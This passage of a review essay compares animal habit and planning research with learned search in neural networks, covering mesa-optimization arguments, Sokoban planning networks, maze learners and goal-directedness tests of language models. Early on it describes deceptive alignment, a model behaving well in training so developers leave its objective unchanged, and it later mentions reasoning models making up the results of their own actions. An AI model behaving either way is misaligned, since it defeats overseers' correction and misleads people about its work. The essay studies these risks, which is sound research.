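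The definition concerns how a system works inside, so a system can perform well without meeting it. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer searched for a way to do that.

Suppose a network learns to find the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. It might learn to aim for doors or for anything red, and its score would be the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, a network that plans routes to red things will reach them efficiently and ignore the doors. A network that has stored a turn for each junction will probably get lost, much as Carr and Watson's rats ran into the end wall of a shortened alley.

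The planning network is more worrying because it stays competent while pursuing the wrong goal. If its model of the world also includes the fact that it is in training, it could behave as its developers want so that they don't change its objective. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. A network with only stored responses has no separate objective to protect.

### Why training might favour search

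Hubinger and colleagues argue that search copes better with variety. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining possibilities. Suppose that an environment contains N situations, each needing a completely different policy, and that training can supply P bits in total. The network's own search adds x bits in whatever situation it faces, but training must spend f(x) bits to build a network that can search that well. The rest goes into tuning stored responses, and has to cover all N situations. Each situation therefore gets

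(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits of optimization, and the model assumes that training finds the x that makes this total largest. For illustration, let P be 1,000 and f(x) be x²:

| Situations (N) | Best x | Bits from stored responses | Total per situation | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 999.75 | 1,000.25 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 5 | 97.5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 50 | 25 | 7.5 | 32.5 | 20 |
| 100 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 | 10 |

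With one situation, search adds almost nothing. With a hundred, training does best to put everything into building a network that searches.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. Readers challenged two of its assumptions in the comments on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a forum version of the argument. One reader pointed out that GPT-2, an early language model, did well on many tasks with a single way of predicting text. If the same responses work in many situations, the effective N is smaller than it looks. Another objected that efficient search needs knowledge of the particular problem, so f(x) should also grow as the environment becomes more varied. The reply was that f(x) only has to be fairly independent of N.

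The other main argument is about compression. A program that can solve any maze is shorter than a list of directions through one long, complicated maze. If gradient descent is biased toward compact solutions, it might produce a maze-solver even when training contains only one maze. *Institutional AI* (2026) repeats both arguments and adds that search is directly useful in tasks that call for planning or strategy.

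Hubinger and colleagues also describe pressures against search. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so searching would not improve a network's play. A penalty on computing time favors responses worked out during training over search when the network runs. Search may also be hard to reach by small improvements, because a network might need a large part of a search algorithm before its score rises. Search is easier, though, for a network that can save intermediate results, because it has longer to finish a calculation.

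### Why training might favour stored responses

Ivan Vendrov (2022) rejects the compression argument in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*. Short programs can be very slow. For example, one of the shortest sorting programs shuffles a list until it happens to be in order, which is far too slow for a long list. A network has a fixed amount of computation for each output, perhaps 50 steps in a row with 100 million multiplications in each. Any computation it uses to compare candidate actions leaves less for producing a better direct response. Vendrov doubts that gradient descent favors short descriptions strongly enough to make up for this loss.

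The design of transformers, the networks behind most language models, adds to the problem. *Searching for Search* (2022) explains that information passes through a transformer's layers in one direction, so no layer can run again on its own output. A network that needed the same search step ten times would have to learn it separately in ten places, losing much of the saving from compression.

This argument is weaker for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Such a model goes through its layers again for each new word, with its earlier words as input, so it can take many more steps on a hard problem than on an easy one. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* accepts that this allows fairly complicated reasoning, even though a single pass through the layers leaves little room for search.

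Vendrov makes an exception for randomly generated mazes, where training might well favour search because there are few shortcuts to learn. He also limits his claim to systems that compare many candidates. A thermostat moves a room towards a target temperature without comparing alternatives, and a network could pursue a goal in a similar way, so showing that a network doesn't search would not show that it has no goal.

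Developers sometimes want to replace planning with stored responses. *Habitizing Diffusion Planning for Efficient and Effective Decision Making* (2025) trains a fast policy from a slow planner and then runs the policy without the planner. The fast policy still generates about five candidate actions, and another network picks the best, so this artificial habit involves a small amount of choosing.

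### Would a larger network still need to search?

Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a network with no built-in search would probably have to learn something like tree search to play chess well. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in the forum discussion. He thought that a large enough collection of learned rules of thumb could play well. He suspected that even if one network did search, a larger one with the same training would not.

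His main example was AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and chooses its moves with a hand-written tree search guided by a network. It still plays well with the search turned off. Hubinger and colleagues replied that it then plays at about the level of an International Master, which is very good but not superhuman, and that the network may be doing some search internally. The example therefore doesn't settle how far heuristics alone can go.

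Shah also pointed out that search works well only if the agent has an accurate model of its options, what they lead to and how good the results are. AlphaZero can simulate chess perfectly because it has the rules. The systems that learned the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft had no perfect simulator, and their developers didn't use AlphaZero's approach.

Another participant proposed a game that heuristics seemingly can't solve. Two players take turns adding an A or a B to a string, and a cryptographic function scrambles the string after every move. The first bit of the string after ten turns decides the winner. The scrambling leaves no useful pattern, so a player has to try out the possible moves. Shah replied that he meant only realistic tasks, which he admitted he couldn't yet define. So they disagree mostly about how many real problems have patterns that a network can exploit.

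John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, argues that critics have too narrow an idea of search. Someone planning a grocery trip first looks for a free hour, because time is scarce, and then picks a shop near wherever they will be, rather than listing and scoring every possible trip. A program solving a maze can similarly ignore the walls at first and use the straight-line distance to the exit as a guide. This kind of search examines far fewer possibilities, so it needs much less computation than Vendrov assumed.

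Wentworth adds that many heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, straight-line distance is useful for planning most road trips, whatever the destination. The successor representation likewise remains useful when rewards change.

Vendrov accepted that general methods for producing heuristics are a strong reason to expect some learned search, but he rejected the compression argument. Thane Ruthenis, commenting on Wentworth's post, argued that another reason to expect search is that agents in the real world often face new problems, whose answers they can't have memorised.

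*Clarifying mesa-optimization* compares a network to a chess grandmaster with one second to move. The grandmaster must rely on heuristics, but developed them partly through years of searching with more time. On this view, networks will contain a messy mixture of heuristics and short searches, and the share of search will grow gradually as models improve. Shah also expected something messy, and thought that such a network might have no single objective. Its behavior in new situations would then be harder to predict, and the network would not necessarily be safer.

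### Reflexes first, a planner later

Scott Alexander, in *Willpower, Human and Machine*, describes how training might produce both kinds of control. A network first learns the equivalent of reflexes. Some of these later combine into a planner, which initially does worse than the reflexes at most things and so rarely gets control. As the planner improves, training gives it control more often. In the meantime, the network may show something like weakness of will, where its planner favours one action but a reflex produces another.

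This resembles the arbitration theories of habit, but control moves in the opposite direction. In the model by Daw and colleagues, the planner controls behavior early in training, whereas Alexander's planner doesn't at first because training hasn't built it yet.

One objection is that a person's long-term planning is a collection of separate routines copied from others, not a general ability that grew out of reflexes. On this view, teenagers think about universities as they finish school because that is what people around them do, and cultures tend to keep the routines that work. Copying would also explain how people learn to order a cake a week in advance, since the reward comes so late that ordinary reward learning would struggle to connect it with the order. If this view is right, there is less reason to expect a general planner to grow out of a network's reflexes.

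The objection rests mostly on introspection, and it can't apply to all planning, because rats find their way around new barriers and seem to consider both arms of a maze at a junction without learning to do so from a culture. The objection is more plausible for plans that span weeks or years. We can't use the developmental studies to decide between the two accounts, because they can't separate the effects of maturation from those of experience.

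### What the animal findings support

The animal results broadly fit the idea that stable, narrow tasks favour stored responses. Mice that spent a week on one interval schedule stopped adjusting when the reward was devalued, and rats stopped pausing at junctions when the correct turns stayed the same. Time pressure also made people rely more on stored values.

Variety seems to favour planning. Rats paused again when the reward moved, and animals that divided their time between two levers for different foods often stayed goal-directed. With practice, people looked further ahead in four-in-a-row, where almost every position is new. Their heuristics also improved, so better heuristics don't always replace search, at least at this level of skill.

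A narrow task doesn't guarantee a habit, since some rats stayed goal-directed through long training with one lever. A changing task may not guarantee planning either. Rats that still seemed to plan after long training on a two-step task may have been following stored rules, because a change that keeps recurring can become part of a stored response. New situations may therefore put more pressure on a network to plan than familiar situations that alternate.

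Training an agent on changing goals does not by itself show that it has learned to search. An agent with a successor representation can adjust to many new rewards without searching, and a network trained on many goals in one unchanging environment might learn a similar representation.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A rat can already plan when it first meets a lever. Byrnes (2020) suggests in *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”* that much of the brain runs a built-in algorithm for modelling the world and planning, while reward signals steer it towards particular goals. Overtraining changes how often the rat plans. A new network starts with random weights and cannot plan, so gradient descent has to create the ability.

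Evolution may be a closer counterpart to gradient descent than a rat's training is, and it produced animals that plan. But evolution shapes brains through a genome, which Hubinger and colleagues think creates extra pressure for compact, general methods, whereas gradient descent sets every weight directly. Overtraining a rat is probably more like taking a model that can already plan and training it further on one narrow task.

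Deliberating also takes animals time, and one theory holds that this lost time is why they eventually stop. A network does the same amount of computation in each pass whether it searches or not, so stopping the search saves no time and can only free some capacity for other work. A model that writes out its reasoning can answer sooner by reasoning less, but training will encourage this only if shorter reasoning earns a better score. Otherwise, the model may lack one of the main pressures that lead animals to form habits.

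Flexible goals seem to make learning harder for people as well. In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025), people could treat new, abstract images as rewards when a goal gave them value, but they learned less well from these images. Keeping a goal in mind probably uses resources that learning also needs. A network that receives its goal as part of every input may not have this difficulty.

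In animals, habits and goal-directed actions depend on partly separate brain circuits, which helps explain how overtrained rats can return to goal-directed control. In an ordinary neural network, the same training signal can change all the weights. Further training could overwrite an ability to plan, leave it unused or build on it. The animal evidence can't show which is most likely.

Devaluation, the usual test for habits, also measures something different from mesa-optimization. It works by changing what the animal wants. If developers stopped rewarding red objects and tested the maze network without further training, a red-seeking planner would behave as before, so it would look habitual even though it was planning every step. A fair devaluation test would have to change the network's own objective, which requires knowing what that objective is.

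### How habits can build into planning

Even if animals usually moved from planning to habit with practice, habits might still contribute to later planning. A child who keeps working out 7 × 8 soon remembers that it is 56. The child no longer calculates that answer, and remembering it makes a harder problem like 37 × 48 manageable.

Stored results can help planning in the same way. The four-in-a-row players may have searched further because they judged positions more quickly, and chunks of actions can help an agent look further ahead. An overtraining experiment with one lever is unlikely to reveal this benefit, because the rat has no harder problem where it could use what it has stored.

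An agent can also learn to think as a habit. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) describes agents that can act on their own internal state as well as on the world. Model-free training can strengthen these internal actions when they lead to better choices. An agent might learn to consider a second option before moving simply because doing so has led to reward in the past, just as a rat learns to press a lever. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports evidence of search inside a network with no built-in planner.

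Reward training can produce planning, but may not do so easily. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it is most likely to build a planner when each added part raises the score before the planner is complete. If a partial planner makes the network perform worse, training may keep improving the network's stored responses instead.

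## What trained networks show about the direction of training

Researchers can test a network repeatedly during training to find out whether it learns to plan. The clearest example is work on Sokoban, a puzzle game. Most other studies examine only finished networks, so they can show that training produced some form of planning, but not whether more training would strengthen or weaken it.

### Planning that appears early in training

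In Sokoban, a player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network on 900,000 levels by model-free reinforcement learning. The network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target, and lost 0.1 for every move. They did not give it the rules or a search procedure, but its design may have made search easier to learn, because it keeps an internal state from one move to the next and runs its three layers three times before each move.

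To test for planning, the researchers gave the network extra thinking steps at the start of a level. They showed it the same position several times and ignored the moves it chose, so it could keep computing but got no new information. A network that only looks up stored responses should gain little from the extra steps.

At the end of training, six thinking steps raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7 percentage points. About 6.9% of the levels changed from failure to success, and 2.2% changed from success to failure. On the levels that the network solved only with the extra steps, it tended to push its first box onto a target about four moves too early without them.

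Taufeeque and colleagues also measured this benefit over two billion moves of training by comparing eight thinking steps with none. Most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million moves. It grew a little more until about 200 million, then stayed flat on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* links the early rise to changes inside a similar network. The researchers saved a copy of the network after every million moves during the first 50 million of 250 million. They trained probes on each copy, which are simple formulas that use the network's internal activity to predict what it will do later. One probe predicted whether a box would leave a given square, and in which direction. Copies with more accurate probes tended to gain more from five thinking steps.

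That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the copies also became better players over this period, and a player who acts consistently is easier to predict. Stronger evidence for planning comes from experiments that changed the network's internal activity, but the researchers ran these only after training.

Still, training seems to have moved the network toward planning early on. The network began with random weights and no ability to plan, and within a small fraction of its training it had learned to use extra time to find better solutions. The test levels didn't overlap with the training levels, so it can't have been recalling memorised solutions. The variety of levels may have favoured planning, as the animal results suggest, but testing that would require a matching network trained on a few repeated levels.

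### Why the benefit of extra time might shrink

The later decline on medium levels looks a little like overtraining in rats, as if the network were replacing planning with stored responses. But it could also have other causes, such as there being fewer failures left for extra time to correct, since the network solved 48% of medium levels after 100 million moves and 77% after two billion.

The network may also have learned to give itself more time to plan. After training, it sometimes walked in a loop without touching a box, although every move lost it points. Most loops began in the first five moves of a level, when a mistake can be hardest to undo. According to the probes, the network's plans were worse than usual at the start of a loop and improved faster during it. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about three quarters of the early loops.

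Taufeeque and colleagues then trained networks that could also stand still, with a smaller penalty than for moving. When the penalty for standing still was smaller, the networks stood still more often, but their total time looping or standing still stayed about the same. This is good evidence that most of the loops served to gain time.

A network that pauses when it needs to will benefit less when an experimenter makes it pause. The researchers suspect that something like this happens on medium levels, where the network may have learned better rules of thumb for when to think. But they measured looping only after training. If looping became more common during training as the benefit of forced thinking fell, their explanation would be much stronger.

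### Inside the finished Sokoban networks

By the end of training, a probe could predict with over 90% accuracy where boxes would move 50 moves later. A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Taufeeque and colleagues also changed the network's internal activity to represent a different box movement. The box then moved as they intended in about half of the cases. The success rate rose to 82% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a case as a success if the box moved as intended in any direction that didn't leave it obviously stuck.

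*Interpreting Emergent Planning* describes a similar test on levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. When the researchers changed its activity to mark the short route as unused and the first square of the long route as part of its path, it took the long route in 90 to 99% of tests, depending on the layer they changed. With random changes of a similar size, it took the long route in about 30%.

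The same researchers saw chains of planned moves grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, until they met. If a chain ran into an obstacle, the network often replaced it with a longer route. In one set of levels, pushing the nearest box straight onto its target blocked a corridor with another box at the far end. The network solved at least half of these levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three thinking steps to do as well when it was 14 squares long, as one would expect if the plan had to spread along the corridor before it could affect the first move.

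Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network improves a plan over time without searching, which they define as producing several plans, evaluating them and picking the best. They looked for a record of how good each plan was and didn't find one. The thinking time a level required also had little relation to the number of positions a standard search program had to examine.

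Later work on the same network weakens that conclusion. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights directly and found parts of the network, which they call path channels, where activity at a square means that a box there will move in a particular direction. Other weights extend a path by a square or so at a time. Obstacles produce negative activity that spreads back along a path and erases it, which lets another route replace it.

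When a box has two possible routes, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one stays active. When the researchers built a level with two equally good routes and removed the connections that carry this suppression, both routes stayed active. So the network chooses between competing plans, at least when they concern the next push of the same box. They found the same mechanism in four more networks that started from different random weights.

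However, a route's strength is a poor measure of its value. The game penalizes every move, but the network's activity doesn't encode a route's length. The network usually takes short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two routes.

They describe the network as a mesa-optimizer, and the case for this is fairly good. The network builds possible routes, drops bad ones and chooses among the rest by a standard that differs slightly from its training reward. The doubt is whether the strength of a route counts as an objective under Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Connecting boxes to targets is also a much narrower goal than the ones that worry safety researchers.

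Similarly, in 2024 Jenner and others found signs of look-ahead inside a chess-playing network. This fits the suggestion that AlphaZero's network may do some searching of its own. But they studied a finished network, so their finding can't show when in training the look-ahead appeared.

### Learning a new maze without new weights

A trained network can also learn without changing its weights, by using its recent inputs. In 2018, Wang and others trained recurrent networks by model-free reinforcement learning on series of related tasks. The networks could then adapt to new problems without further weight changes, and on the two-step task they made the choices a planner would make. But Akam and colleagues showed that stored rules can produce the same choices on this task, so behaviour alone is weak evidence of planning.

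Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, examined the inner workings of such a learner. They trained small transformers, using the correct moves as targets, to read a record of someone exploring a maze, including any rewards found, and give the best move from a particular place. Every place in the test mazes looked new, so the transformers could not rely on stored responses to familiar places.

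In a grid of 25 squares, the models usually performed nearly as well as possible after encountering the reward once. Even when the record contained only a roundabout route, they found a shortcut in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random moves.

Fang and Rajan tested whether the model was following stored values. In tree-shaped mazes, they could reliably read a place's value from the model's activity only within two or three steps of the reward, so these values could not have guided it from further away. They then tested for step-by-step planning. When the model was choosing, they blocked its access to memories of the places between it and the reward. It still chose correctly, so it wasn't tracing the route at that point.

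The network had done much of the computation earlier, while reading the record. In the branching mazes, it marked its memories of the places on the path from the entrance to the reward. At the moment of choice, it could look up its memories of the current place. If they were marked, it took the turn that led to the reward, and otherwise it headed back towards the entrance. This works well because only six of the 127 places in the test maze require a turn deeper into the maze.

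In the open grid, the model instead combined its memories into a rough map, worked out the direction of the reward and moved that way. This method would probably fail if walls blocked the direct route.

These models are therefore hard to place between habit and planning. Like a Dyna agent, they compute useful results before they have to make a choice, and store them. But a Dyna agent stores long-run values, while these models store facts about the layout of a particular maze. They can build a new set of facts immediately for the next maze, so immediate adaptation doesn't show that a network is searching through routes when it acts. Fang and Rajan analysed only finished models, so it is unclear whether longer training would keep these shortcuts or replace them with a more general method.

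### Language models and their goals

In 2023, Momennejad and others gave language models written versions of planning problems, including reward and transition revaluation. The models solved problems with some simple layouts but often proposed routes that didn't exist or that looped. Language models have improved so much since then that these failures are a poor guide to how current models perform.

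Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model received a complete map of a grid as text, reasoned in writing and then chose one move at a time. About 97% of its moves were optimal in grids 7 squares wide, and 79% in grids 15 squares wide. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no reliable difference, so the model wasn't depending on familiar layouts.

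Some grids had a locked door between the model and its goal. The model always fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Of its suboptimal moves, 75% went towards the key.

This resembles a habit, because the key attracted the model even when it was useless. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys bring progress in games. But it might also have predicted that the key could turn out to be useful, like the students in the contingency experiments who kept responding because they misjudged the task. The bias was also small in practice, since 97% of the model's moves in these grids were the best available.

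The researchers used probes to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its activity. On average, about 58% of its wrong moves would have been right on that map, so many of its errors may come from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Before the model reasoned in writing, its activity contained a more accurate map and slightly more information about moves five or more steps ahead. After reasoning, the map was less accurate, but the next move was easier to predict (66% against 42%). Reasoning seems to turn a rough view of the whole problem into a decision about the next step.

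That interpretation needs stronger evidence. Unlike in the Sokoban experiments, changing activity in a single layer didn't alter the model's choices. Only changes across all layers at once had an effect, so the model may not use the particular map the probes found. The study also tested the model only after training.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured something else under the same name. They define goal-directedness as how fully a model uses the abilities it has to reach a goal it has been given:

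goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

Suppose a model must measure two blocks with an inaccurate ruler, then build the tallest tower it can from them. Random choices would give a tower of 15 cm on average, and full use of its measuring skill would give 18 cm. If its towers average 17 cm, its score is 2/3. The researchers estimated the best possible result by testing measuring, planning and building separately.

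Most of the models the researchers tested in spring 2025 were not fully goal-directed. Many took too few measurements when measuring was part of a larger task, although they measured more carefully when it was the whole task. Prompts that encouraged the models helped only a little. The researchers left out reasoning models, which often made up the results of their own actions, so the scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

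A high score wouldn't rule out habits either, since an overtrained rat also makes good use of its abilities while it still wants the food. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with another of their metrics, which counts how often a model repeats a measurement. A model may keep measuring to improve its estimate, or because it has fallen into repeating itself.

### A devaluation experiment for AI agents

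Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose a more direct test in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, but they have not yet run it. They want to know whether compulsive behaviour in people comes from weak goal-directed control or from overly strong habits. The two explanations make different predictions about long training, so the experiment would also show whether long training makes an agent habitual.

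Two identical copies of an agent would learn to earn rewards by responding to cues, one training briefly and the other for much longer. The experimenters would then make an outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling both copies about the change. They would test both copies without feedback, as in an extinction test. Animal experimenters have to compare different animals or test the same animal at different times, but these copies would differ only in how long they had trained.

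If the agent keeps responding for the worthless outcome, the explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Effect of training length | Knowledge of what each response earns | Effect of silencing the link from cue to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | Similar after brief and long training | Poor | Agent keeps responding |
| Excess habit | Agent keeps responding only after long training | Intact | Agent stops responding |

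A language model might keep responding after long training because its training text describes overtrained animals and people doing so. To check this, Schulz and Scheuber would have models from other companies predict the result in advance. They would also test an untrained copy given only a description of the training. If that copy behaved the same way, the experiment couldn't show that training had produced a habit. They audited 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or produced comparable states in them, and found that none of those on machines trained on text had ruled out this kind of explanation.

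Silencing the link from cue to response would give the strongest evidence, because the agent's input text would stay the same. But researchers would first have to find separate parts of the network for habits and for goal-directed control, and an ordinary network may not have them.

The devaluation itself may also fail if the agent has learned to pursue something other than the reward, like the maze network that seeks red objects. A useful check would be whether the agent avoids the devalued outcome when it can get that outcome in another way.

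Comparing one briefly trained copy of a network with one extensively trained copy could also miss a rise in sensitivity to devaluation followed by a fall. Some rats became sensitive to devaluation only after weeks of practice, and the Sokoban network's use of extra time rose quickly, then changed slowly in ways that depended on the difficulty of the level. Researchers could save copies of a network throughout training and run the devaluation test on dozens of them.
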